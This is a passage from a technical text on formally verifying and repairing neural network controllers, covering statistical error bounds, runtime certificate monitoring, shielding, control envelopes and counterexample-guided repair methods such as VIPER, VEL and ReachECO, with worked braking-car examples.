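The bound can come from a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the model's error changes with speed. Suppose engineers measure the braking rate exactly at speeds 0.5 m/s apart, and the model is off by at most 0.2 m/s² at those speeds. If the error changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, it can grow by another 0.05 m/s² between measurements, since no speed in the tested range is more than 0.25 m/s from a measured one. The total error is then at most 0.25 m/s². This bound holds only if the assumed rate of change is large enough.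 The steepest change in the data gives only a minimum value for the constant, because the measurements could miss a narrow dip in braking between two test speeds.

Gaussian processes handle noisy measurements. They fit a distribution of functions to the data, which gives a prediction and a standard deviation at each state. Under suitable assumptions, the true function stays within a known number of standard deviations of the prediction at all states at once, with a chosen probability such as 95%. The engineer has to make assumptions about the noise and about how smooth the function is, expressing the smoothness through a formula called a kernel and a limit on the function's complexity. If the true plant is rougher than assumed, the bound can be too narrow where there is little data.

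Scenario optimisation can bound the error without assuming smoothness. If the largest error in 300 independent tests is 0.25, we can be 95% confident that a new test drawn the same way has at most a 1% chance of an error above 0.25. Conformal prediction is similar but bounds the error of the next run directly. An engineer records the model's largest error in each of 99 runs and takes the 95th smallest. The next run's largest error is at most that value with probability at least 95%, provided all 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This probability is an average over the recorded runs and the next one, so it may be much lower from a particular starting state.

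The Lipschitz and Gaussian-process bounds cover every state, so a proof for all time can use them. If such a bound holds with 95% confidence, so does the conclusion. The remaining 5% is the chance that the data gave a wrong bound, which could affect every run. Scenario and conformal bounds cover one new sample or run, so repeated use weakens them. If a bound held independently with probability 95% at each step, it would hold at all 100 steps of a run only 0.6% of the time. This is why the conformal example scores whole runs. Retraining the controller after measuring the errors can also invalidate the bound, because the new controller visits different states and the old runs are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

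### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

If each run fails independently with probability p, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. The same calculation gave the earlier figure of about 600 tests to find a fault affecting 0.5% of starting speeds.

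If the failure rate per hour is constant, the number of hours replaces n. Aviation regulators allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 running continuously. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. Changing the controller restarts the count, unless the engineer has other evidence that the old results still apply.

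A simulator can accumulate hours faster, but the result then applies only to the simulator. A supermartingale certificate needs no test runs and could in principle prove a probability of one in a billion, since the certificate's logarithm would only have to reach 20.7. But the proof assumes a noise distribution, and evidence about that distribution's rare values is limited by the amount of data, just as testing is. If a year of hourly wind records contains no gust above some strength, it shows with 95% confidence only that such gusts occur less than once in 2,920 hours, and even that assumes the hours are independent. A tighter bound requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

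### When conditions change after deployment

Distribution shift occurs when the plant's operating conditions differ from those in the model or the data. A worst-case guarantee still holds if how often each disturbance occurs changes, but only while every disturbance stays within its limit.

A probabilistic certificate may remain valid when the noise changes somewhat. The cart's function 2^(x−3) still decreases on average for any gust probability below 1/3, so its bound of 0.8% holds throughout that range. The steeper function gave a better bound of 0.06%, but it fails once the gust probability exceeds 0.256. At a gust probability of 0.4, both have failed and the cart falls off the pier in 4% of runs. An engineer who is unsure of the noise may therefore prefer the weaker bound.

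Statistical guarantees are the most sensitive to changes in operating conditions. The car that brakes at 9.9 m fails in 0.5% of runs when starting speeds are spread evenly. If half the drivers on a real road approached at 10 m/s, it would fail in at least half of the runs on that road. In general, if the new conditions change the probability of any event by at most η, a proved bound of p on the failure probability becomes p + η. A shift of 0.1% therefore raises a bound of 5% only to 5.1%, but raises a bound of one in a billion to about one in a thousand.

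*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) presents a way to detect, while the system runs, that a certificate no longer holds. For a deterministic certificate, one observed step in the wrong direction is enough to show this. For a random plant, such steps also happen by chance, so the monitor accumulates evidence by placing bets. In the paper's example, under the model, a robot slips backwards in a quarter of its steps. A slip scores ¾ and a forward step scores −¼, so the average score is zero if the model is right. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and after each step multiplies it by 1 + λ × score, where the stake λ is between 0 and 1.

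While the certificate's condition holds, no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, an alarm that sounds when the wealth reaches 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely. If the robot begins to slip in half its steps, the wealth takes about 32 steps to reach 20 with a stake of 0.5. If it slips in 30% of its steps, even the best constant stake takes about 470 steps.

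Monitors can miss small changes. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's output by 5%, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet each version of the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of 50 runs. At 20%, every version raised an alarm in every run, typically after 1,300 to 2,300 observations. Giving more weight to past observations from nearby states helps when the condition fails only in parts of the state space. On their control tasks, this raised the average detection rate from 30% to 84%.

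The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate still holds, and an alarm can come too late to prevent an accident. With the robot's scores and a stake of 0.5, the seven gusts that push the cart off the pier would raise the wealth only to 9.3.

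## Proving a simpler program or safety filter instead of the network

Proving that a neural network controller meets its specification usually gets harder as the network grows, even when the plant has only a few variables. Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by proving properties of something simpler than the network. They can replace the network with a simple program that imitates it, let a verified filter overrule the network while it runs, or prove that a set of actions is safe and then check that the network always picks from that set.

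### Decision trees that imitate the network

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of comparisons, such as "is the gap below 10 m?". Each route through the tree is a short list of linear inequalities, which SMT solvers handle well. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, presented VIPER, a method that trains a tree to imitate a network. The network serves as the oracle:

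1. Run the controller and record the states it visits. The network is in control in the first round, and the latest tree in later rounds.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Resample the data so that states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
4. Train a new tree and return to step 1. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

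The weight in step 3 is the difference in expected future reward between the best and the worst action. If that difference is 100 points in one state and 0.1 in another, the first state is a thousand times as likely to be drawn. To get a perfect score on the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while an earlier method that treats all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the real game, so they proved safety for a simplified version in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. The ball starts in the upper half of a screen 20 units high and moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so it should return to the upper half within 40 steps. If the solver shows that it always does, the same argument applies after each return, so analyzing 40 steps is enough to prove that the controller never loses.

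The solver found a counterexample for the 31-node tree, in which the paddle oscillates near the edge of the screen and can miss the ball. Either adding a node to the tree or making the paddle one unit longer allowed the proof to succeed in under five seconds, though lengthening the paddle changes the plant rather than the controller. The original network did not fail in this case, so extracting the tree from it probably introduced the fault. The proof covers only the tree, so an engineer who relies on it has to deploy the tree rather than the network.

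The results for balancing a pole on a cart are weaker. A tree with three nodes kept the pole up in every test, but Bastani and colleagues proved it safe for only ten steps, using a linear approximation of the dynamics. When the cart had to stay in place, neither the tree nor the network from this approach was stable. They instead proved stability for a tree that imitated a classical controller. That proof uses a polynomial approximation of the dynamics and guarantees convergence only from within 0.03 of the target in each variable.

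Harder tasks need larger trees. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4% less than the network. The study reports no safety proof for this tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not give the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow the calculations in such deep trees. A solver can still check them, but an engineer may not be able to tell whether one makes sense by reading it.

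### Tables and short programs

The simpler controller can also be a table. Abstraction-based synthesis divides the state space into cells, estimates where each action leads from each cell, and works backwards from a deadline to find the best action. With 100 settings for each of two actuators, it has to consider 10,000 actions per cell. Sun and Shoukry (2021) reduce this number in *NNSynth* by first training a network, then considering only actions close to the network's choice. If they allow two settings on either side for each actuator, 25 actions remain. They report speed-ups of more than 50 or even 100 times on systems with many variables.

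The final controller is the table. The guarantee is a probability of success within a fixed number of steps, averaged over the starting states, so the probability from a particular start may be lower. Sun and Shoukry also fit the unknown part of the plant with a Gaussian process and treat its uncertainty as independent noise at each step. A modelling error would repeat whenever the plant returned to the same state, so the calculated probability could be too high.

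Tables can take up a lot of memory. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) compresses a finished table into a network and keeps a small look-up table alongside it, so that the two together still represent the controller correctly. This is straightforward to check because the original table has finitely many cells.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, extract a short program together with a proof of its safety. The user supplies a program sketch, such as

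action = θ₁·angle + θ₂·angular velocity

for a pendulum. A random search adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ to bring the program close to the network, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states. For one pendulum it found −12.05 and −5.87. Sum-of-squares programming then looks for a polynomial barrier, which supplies an invariant for the program.

One formula may not be safe from every starting state, so the method uses a form of CEGIS to find several:

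1. Choose a starting state that no invariant covers yet.
2. Fit a program for the starting states around it and look for an invariant.
3. If the search fails, halve the size of the region and try again.
4. If it succeeds, keep the program and its invariant, and return to step 1 until the invariants cover all starting states.

In an example with two state variables, x and y, the first program was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant left out the starting state (2.249, 2), so the loop added a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two invariants together covered every starting state. The final controller checks which invariant contains the current state and runs the matching program. A counterexample here is a starting state without a proof, so it may not lead to a failure. The loop can run forever, because the regions can keep shrinking.

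### Shielding the network at run time

The extracted program is safe, but it usually performs worse than the network. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the network in control and use the program as a shield that replaces potentially unsafe actions. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state. If that state lies inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield substitutes the program's action, which is proven to keep the state inside.

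For example, suppose the braking car from earlier sections is closing at 10 m/s, so it needs 10 m to stop. Its controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 1 m between decisions. At a gap of 11.2 m, holding speed until the next decision leaves 10.2 m, so the shield allows it. At 10.8 m, holding speed would leave only 9.8 m, so the shield brakes. This check does not depend on how the network reached its decision or how many neurons it has.

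Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems in simulation, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. Seven of the networks never failed, and their shields never intervened. Without a shield, the other eight failed in 8 to 371 runs, and the study reports that shielding prevented every unsafe action. The table shows a selection of the systems. Overhead is the extra running time, and the last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles.

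| System | State variables | Failed runs without shield | Interventions with shield | Overhead | Shielded network | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
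| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shielded network settled faster than the program on all 15 systems, and on the self-driving task it was 3.5 times as fast. The study does not give settling times for the unshielded networks, so it doesn't show how much the interventions reduced performance.

The proofs are for models that advance in Euler steps of 0.01 seconds, and they don't cover the motion between steps. The published algorithm predicts a single next state, but if the model includes disturbances, the shield has to check every next state they allow.

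### Shields from temporal logic and barrier functions

*Follow the STARs* (2025) traces shielding back to software that monitors running programs and to the formal supervision of feedback controllers. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning, with specifications in temporal logic. Their shield can be placed before the learner to give it a list of safe actions, or after it to correct unsafe choices.

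To build such a shield, a program computes the losing set on a finite model of the plant. Suppose the car acts once per second, its speed is 0, 5 or 10 m/s, and the gap d comes in steps of 0.5 m. The program starts with the collision states, where d < 0. The first round adds the states from which both coasting and braking lead to a collision within a second, which are those with gaps below 2.5 m at 5 m/s and below 7.5 m at 10 m/s. The second round raises the limit at 10 m/s to 10 m, because braking from any smaller gap leaves the car at 5 m/s with a gap below 2.5 m. The third round adds nothing, so the losing set is complete. The shield then blocks any action that leads into this set.

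*It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), which builds shields for systems with timing constraints, requires that the shielded system satisfy the specification and that the shield intervene only when safety would otherwise be at risk. Without the second requirement, a shield could prevent collisions by always braking. Braking at 11.2 m in the earlier example would violate that requirement.

When actions vary continuously, a filter based on a control barrier function can adjust them by the smallest necessary amount. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada presented this method in 2014, using adaptive cruise control as an example. At each moment, the filter applies the action closest to the network's that satisfies the barrier condition B′ ≥ −αB. Suppose the car can brake at any rate a up to 5 m/s², with B = d − v²/10 and α = 1 per second. The condition becomes

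a ≥ 5(1 − B/v).

At 10 m/s, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder when the gap is 15 m, and fully when the gap is 10 m. If the network outputs a braking command of 1 m/s² at a gap of 15 m, the filter raises it to 2.5 m/s², but it leaves a command of 4 m/s² unchanged. The calculation assumes the filter acts continuously, so a filter that acts every 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin.

Some requirements cannot be violated by any single step. For example, a robot that must keep returning to its charger can always delay the trip by one more step without breaking the rule. *Follow the STARs* builds shields for such requirements. Other requirements depend on assumptions about the environment that may turn out to be false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detects failed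 assumptions during operation and repairs the specification automatically. The resulting shield can guarantee only what the repaired specification requires, and the repair begins only after an assumption has failed.

Most shields also need a known plant model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) allows for uncertain probabilities, such as a gust whose chance of occurring at each step is known only to be between 20% and 30%. It proves that the shield permits exactly the controllers that are safe for every probability in the range. If the ranges come from data, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

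*RECREG* (October 2026) learns a backup controller when the dynamics are unknown. One version estimates a plant model and gives statistical guarantees for a limited number of steps ahead. The other learns the probability of safety directly, with a proof that the estimate converges given enough training. The proof does not bound the risk at any point before then.

Shields remain uncommon in reinforcement learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this mainly to a lack of software that connects shield synthesis to standard training tools. It extends a tool called Tempest to make this connection and supplies ready-made models for Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds, but users still have to build models for other tasks.

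### Proving an envelope and checking the network against it

A shield has to run whenever the network does, unless an engineer can prove that the shield would never intervene. The proof requires a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are permitted in each state.

For the car with 0.1-second decisions, the envelope always permits braking, and it permits coasting if d ≥ v²/10 + 0.1v. The invariant is d ≥ v²/10. An engineer can prove by hand that every permitted action preserves the invariant. For more complex plants, KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, can check such a proof even when the differential equations have no solution formula. VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues used for the cruise controller, then turns the envelope into a formula about the network. For the car, the verifier looks for a state where

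v²/10 ≤ d < v²/10 + 0.1v and the network coasts.

The first section described a controller that starts to brake when the gap shrinks to v²/10 + 0.5 m, which is safe if it measures the gap continuously. If it decides only every 0.1 seconds, it fails this check above 5 m/s. For example, at 10 m/s with a gap of 10.8 m, it coasts until the next decision and then has too little room to stop.

If the verifier finds no such state and the car starts inside the invariant, the car is safe at all times. The network picks a permitted action, and the envelope proof shows that the car then stays safe until the next decision and is still inside the invariant when it comes. The same reasoning applies at every later decision. The network verifier doesn't have to track the plant's motion over time because the envelope already accounts for it. Teuber and colleagues prove the general theorem by translating the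 network into a program in the same logic as the plant and showing that the envelope permits everything this program does.

The formulas often contain squares, which many network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues bound each nonlinear term above and below with straight-line pieces, then run an ordinary verifier on the result. Any violation it finds lies in a region where the ReLU network is linear, so an exact solver can check the original condition there using just one variable per network input. This removes false alarms without encoding the whole network in the solver.

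They applied the method to networks that tell pilots how fast to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, using an envelope from earlier work. Each network has 270 ReLU units. They checked eight cases with the other aircraft in level flight, one for each previous instruction. They proved two safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one failure, the network's instruction changes from climb to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The two cases proved safe for level flight had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. None of the proofs cover the network's "clear of conflict" output.

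### The neural car study

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies all these uses of an envelope to a car on a single-lane highway. The car ahead may brake or accelerate at any time. The controlled car makes a control decision at least every T seconds, and its brakes may be weaker than those of the car ahead. The central condition is that the cars would not collide if both braked until they stopped. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the car ahead can brake at 5 m/s², and the car behind is guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s². They need 40 m and 50 m to stop, so the gap must exceed 10 m. If the car behind holds its speed for another 0.1 seconds before braking, it needs 2 m more.

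KeYmaera X verified the envelope, but neither network stayed inside it. The first had 14,917 regions of counterexamples, and simulations started from them produced 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network on traffic with frequent emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations started from them again produced thousands of crashes.

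They also used the envelope to filter the first network. With the car ahead braking, the unfiltered network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs that started inside the invariant. It never crashed with a monitor that replaced every forbidden action with braking, or with a shield that chose the permitted action the network ranked highest. Both filters raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5, because a crash ends the run. Filtering can therefore improve performance when the network is bad enough.

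The simulator did not match the model the researchers had proved safe. In its default settings, the "brake" command could make a slow car speed up, so the researchers changed the settings and trained their own networks. In 221 simulated crashes, the second network's car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof rules out. When the simulator took smaller Euler steps, braking no longer led to a crash in these cases, but the network's own actions still did in almost all of them. The shield normally checks that the surroundings behave as modelled, but this check would have switched the shield off in most states, so the researchers relaxed the check. The zero crash rates are therefore good test results, but the proof does not strictly apply to the simulator.

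### The costs of relying on a filter

A shield needs an accurate plant model and an accurate measurement of the state. If the car's sensor reads 11.2 m when the true gap is 10.8 m, the shield lets the car hold its speed of 10 m/s, which leaves a gap of 9.8 m, and the car hits the vehicle ahead at about 1.4 m/s despite full braking. To allow for an error of up to 0.4 m, the shield must require a reading of at least 11.4 m before letting the car hold that speed. An envelope proof must also allow for this error.

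A safe action must also exist in every state the shield may face. If the car starts 8 m away at 10 m/s, no shield can keep it safe. The programs that Zhu and colleagues extract abort outside their invariants. Actions proved safe separately can also conflict. Prebet and colleagues prove that a car can avoid a collision with a car behind it by accelerating and with a car ahead by braking, but they consider these situations separately. A car with traffic close ahead and behind can't do both, so a proof that it avoids collisions must cover all three vehicles.

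The invariant may rule out safe actions. A more detailed one permits more actions but takes longer to evaluate. When Zhu and colleagues raised the degree of the invariant's polynomial from 4 to 8 on a self-driving task, interventions fell by only 4%, while the overhead rose from 7% to 27%.

Networks trained without a shield may need constant correction from one. In the eight-car platoon, the network often output another unsafe action immediately after a correction, so the shield intervened several times in a row. When Zhu and colleagues added an obstacle to a self-driving task, they kept the old network and built a new shield, which intervened about 108 times per run. Building the shield took under seven minutes, while training a network of that size took at least 25. A new shield can therefore be a quick way to handle a changed requirement, but its program may then be in control for much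 of the difficult part of the task.

Training with the shield in place lets the network adapt to the corrections. As Mitsch points out, it also limits learning to actions already proved safe, and the network may never experience the consequences of the actions the shield blocks. Removing the shield later would require a separate proof. Mitsch proposes adding the envelope's safety margin to the reward. Coasting at 10 m/s would score +0.2 m at a gap of 11.2 m and −0.2 m at 10.8 m, so the network would learn to avoid coasting at the shorter gap before it caused a crash.

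## Repairing the controller when the proof fails

A run-time filter lets an engineer keep a network that failed verification. Without one, the engineer has to change something before a proof can succeed, and the right change depends on why the proof failed. In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, Wang and Zhu (2023) suggest three causes for a failed reachability proof. The controller may actually reach an unsafe state, the over-approximation may include unsafe states that no run reaches, or a run may be unsafe only between control decisions. Reinforcement learning usually records states only at decision times, so training reveals neither approximation errors nor violations between decisions.

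### Finding the cause

An engineer can start by replaying the counterexample on the plant's original equations, without the verifier's approximations. The replay needs short time steps. At 10 m/s with a decision every 0.1 seconds, a car moves 1 m between decisions, so a replay that checks for collisions only at decision times could miss one with an obstacle half a metre wide.

If the replayed run breaks the specification, the counterexample is real, and the engineer has to check whether any controller could have avoided the violation. If the run starts in the losing set, no controller could have avoided it, so the starting set or the plant has to change. If the run depends on a disturbance that cannot occur in practice, the specification is too strict. Otherwise, the controller needs repair.

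If the replayed run is safe, the counterexample may be spurious, produced by the over-approximation. One safe run does not prove this, because reachability tools usually report a whole set that touches the unsafe states. The engineer can search for the starting state whose run comes closest to the unsafe states. If the search finds no violation, the next step is to tighten the approximation by splitting the starting set, checking shorter stretches of time, or using sets that suffer less from the wrapping effect. If the proof then succeeds, the controller can stay as it is.

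When the verifier times out, it produces no counterexample to replay. The engineer can split the problem into smaller boxes or simplify the network. Retraining for robustness can also help, as it did for the navigation controller in the reachability competition.

### Changing the network's weights

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write repair as an optimisation problem:

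minimise J(θ) subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every allowed input x.

Here θ contains the weights of the network f_θ, J measures how poorly the network does its task or how far it has moved from the original, and s is non-negative when the output meets the specification. There are infinitely many inputs, so repair methods impose the condition only at the counterexamples found so far, then run the verifier again.

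Boetius and colleagues prove that this loop ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons. They show that it can run forever for ReLU networks with unbounded inputs, or when the counterexamples are arbitrary rather than the worst ones. It is still unknown whether the loop always ends for ReLU networks with bounded inputs, the case that matters most for controllers. In their experiments, repairing ACAS Xu networks was faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample than when it always found the worst one. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them usually took more time than it saved.

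The simplest way to remove counterexamples is to add them to the training data, as Teuber and colleagues did for their cruise controller. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) notes that gradient training may not fix even the known counterexamples. Its method, tested on a lower-leg prosthesis, instead treats the counterexamples as hard constraints and finds new weights by global optimisation. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) does this one layer at a time with mixed-integer programming, but reports that the problem becomes hard to solve for robots with large input spaces. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) uses penalties, which can change several layers at once but do not guarantee that the network satisfies the constraints.

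Repair with hard constraints requires a correct output for each counterexample. For a controller, that output may be unclear because an action's consequences can appear many steps later. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) trains a second network to estimate whether an action is safe. That network can also be wrong, so the method repairs it together with the controller.

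New weights can also break behaviour that was correct. To prevent this, *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, 2023) uses a random search whose objective includes a barrier to protect starting states from which the controller already succeeds. Another option is to patch the controller locally. REASSURE, by Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li, adds small networks that change the output only around faulty regions. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) changes the part of the controller that is active at one counterexample, with extra constraints to keep the rest safe.

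A local patch changes the network's output only in the patched region, but it can change how the plant behaves afterwards. If the patch makes a car brake earlier, the car reaches later positions at different speeds, and the unpatched part of the controller may fail in those states. The patched controller therefore needs a new closed-loop proof.

Repair is probably harder than verification because, as in synthesis, the task is to decide whether there is a solution that works for every input. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, also limits how many weights may change, so that the rest of the safety case remains valid. He places the problem one level above NP in the hierarchy of complexity classes if the new weights come from a finite grid, and in a class defined by polynomial equations over real numbers if they can vary continuously. Both results are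 upper bounds on the difficulty, and he conjectures that they are exact. Tools often search over continuous weights and then round them. Wurm treats this as a change of problem, so the final proof should be about the rounded weights.

### Training on the verifier's own sets

Wang and Zhu's tool, VEL, uses a training loss that measures how far the sets computed by the verifier violate the specification, so it doesn't have to separate real counterexamples from spurious ones. If the goal is to finish within 0.05 of a target and the last computed set extends to 0.08, the loss is 0.03, whether or not a real run ends that far away. Training can lower the loss by making the controller safer or by making it easier to analyse, and a loss of zero proves that the controller meets the specification.

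The verifier, Flow*, gives no gradients, so VEL shifts the controller's parameters slightly in random directions, reruns the verifier and estimates the gradient from the change in the loss. This takes many verifier runs, so VEL uses short programs instead of networks. For an oscillator with two state variables, the program uses a single if-then-else to choose between two linear formulas, and verifying the final version took 1.7 seconds. Two other tools each took over 100 seconds to analyse a small network on a similar task. VEL blends the two branches so that the program has no sudden jumps. The proof covers this blended version, so this is the version to deploy.

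VEL produced verified controllers for all 14 benchmarks. Seven passed without repair. The other seven had performed well in tests but failed verification because of approximation errors, and VEL repaired them in 2 to 196 seconds. Wang and Zhu do not prove that the loss always reaches zero.

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on counterexamples | Nothing for certain | Nothing until a new proof succeeds |
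| Constrained optimisation of the weights | Closeness to the original, if the objective includes it | Correct outputs at the listed inputs, if the solver finds a solution |
| Local patch | Outputs outside the patched regions | Correct outputs inside those regions |
| Training on the verifier's sets | Nothing for certain | A closed-loop proof, if the loss reaches zero |

### How ReachECO finds a repair

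*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) combines local patches with a closed-loop proof. Its method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called cells, and take one fixed action in each. The verifier can therefore use the exact action and only has to approximate the plant.

1. **Forward reachability.** ReachECO computes boxes that contain all possible states at each step and splits them at cell boundaries. It checks that the plant avoids the unsafe set until the next decision and does not enter any state already known to be losing.
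2. **Obligations.** Each box that fails this check becomes an obligation to find a safe continuation, at first for one step.
3. **Search for a continuation.** ReachECO tries other actions. An action is acceptable only if every box it can lead to also has an acceptable action, and so on for the required number of steps.
4. **Backtracking.** If no action works, ReachECO moves the obligation one step earlier and requires a continuation one step longer. It can also add boxes to its known losing set if every available action leads into that set.
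5. **Joint solution.** Each successful search produces a constraint that lists all the actions that worked. A constraint solver then chooses one action per cell to satisfy every constraint, preferring actions close to the original.
6. **Renewed verification.** Forward reachability resumes from the earliest step that the changes could affect. It ends at the time limit, or earlier if the new boxes lie inside the previous ones, which proves safety for all time.

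Suppose the braking car decides once per second whether to coast or brake at 5 m/s², and its controller brakes only at gaps below 9 m. It starts at 10 m/s with a gap of 29 to 29.9 m. After two seconds the gap is 9 to 9.9 m, and coasting again would cause a collision. ReachECO tries braking instead, which avoids a collision for the next second. But the gap is then 1.5 to 2.4 m, and the car, still moving at 5 m/s, needs 2.5 m to stop.

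ReachECO marks this box as losing, goes back a step and finds that the box from 9 to 9.9 m is losing too. One step earlier, at 19 to 19.9 m, braking works because it leaves the car 11.5 to 12.4 m away at 5 m/s, and the original controller then stops it with at least 4 m to spare. The final repair changes the action only at 19 to 19.9 m, because the car then never reaches the later boxes at 10 m/s.

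Constraints can conflict when two boxes in the same cell need different actions, such as steering left in one and right in the other. ReachECO then backtracks on constraints from the current round to find an earlier repair. It may also drop constraints from previous rounds to make room for ones that have reached the starting step. If the constraints at the starting step conflict with each other, ReachECO returns "unknown".

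ReachECO also filters out some spurious failures. To save time, it merges boxes that fall in the same cell, which can add states the system can't reach. When a merged box fails, ReachECO recomputes it from the earlier boxes without merging. When a failure occurs between decisions, it rechecks the failure using time segments a tenth as long.

The experiments use Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which are trained by gradient descent but run as circuits of small lookup tables. The patch is an additional circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the output. The correction is exactly zero everywhere else.

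### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems.

**Soundness.** Any controller that ReachECO returns is safe up to the time limit, or for all time if the boxes stopped spreading. This guarantee requires that the computed sets contain every real run and that ReachECO recomputes every step affected by a change. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the plant reaches the goal.

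**Termination.** ReachECO always stops if there are finitely many starting boxes, cells, actions and time steps, and the constraint solver finds a solution whenever one exists. The proof resembles the one for CEGIS with finitely many candidates, because each new constraint rules out the current controller. We can infer little about run time from this, since the number of possible controllers can be enormous. One cruise-control experiment had 6,724 cells and up to 12 choices for each, which allows more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ controllers.

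**Relative completeness.** Suppose some controller with the same cells and actions passes the verifier's checks from every starting box when the verifier uses the final losing set and does no merging. If the termination assumptions hold and ReachECO searches all actions, it then returns a safe controller, though not necessarily the same one. A corollary extends this result to a limited search that includes the actions such a controller would take.

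An "unknown" answer therefore doesn't rule out repair, which might succeed with smaller cells, more actions or tighter sets. Kresse and colleagues concede that searching all actions is mostly unrealistic, so the corollary is the relevant result for their experiments.

### Cruise control

The first test uses the cruise-control model of Teuber and colleagues, including its unrealistically strong brakes. Before repair, five trained controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of test runs. ReachECO proved all five repaired controllers safe for all time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

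Knowledge of the losing set greatly reduced the run time. These are averages over the five controllers, with starting gaps of up to 30 m:

| Losing-set information | Time |
|---|---|
| None, and none learned during repair | 163 s |
| Learned during repair | 29 s |
| Learned during repair, with full braking as the only alternative action | 5 s |
| Approximate set computed beforehand | 11 s |
| Exact set | 3 s |

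If the exact losing set is known, every search needs to look only one step ahead. In the braking example, ReachECO would have rejected coasting at 19 m immediately, because coasting leads to a gap below 10 m at 10 m/s.

The next table compares methods for starting gaps of up to 100 m. STLGym fine-tunes the network with a reward based on the smallest gap so far in each run.

| Method | Safety information | Proved safe | Time | States with a changed action |
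|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Losing set | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining the same type of controller | Losing set | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
| Retraining a ReLU network | Losing set | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| REASSURE patches on a ReLU network | Losing set | Not checked | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | Unsafe set | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| STLGym on a ReLU network | Unsafe set | No | 47 s | 41% |

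Collisions still occurred in sampled runs at every checkpoint of all five STLGym trainings, so Kresse and colleagues did not attempt a proof. They could not check the network patched by REASSURE because the verifier did not support it.

The comparison favours ReachECO in some respects. In the fifth row, it was also given full braking as the action to try, a useful hint for this task. The searches at 100 m go at least 11 steps deep, and trying all 11 possible actions at each of 11 steps would give about 285 billion sequences. The starting boxes also excluded the known losing set, so someone had to work out that set beforehand, even where the repair method did not use it.

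### Spacecraft docking and a car among obstacles

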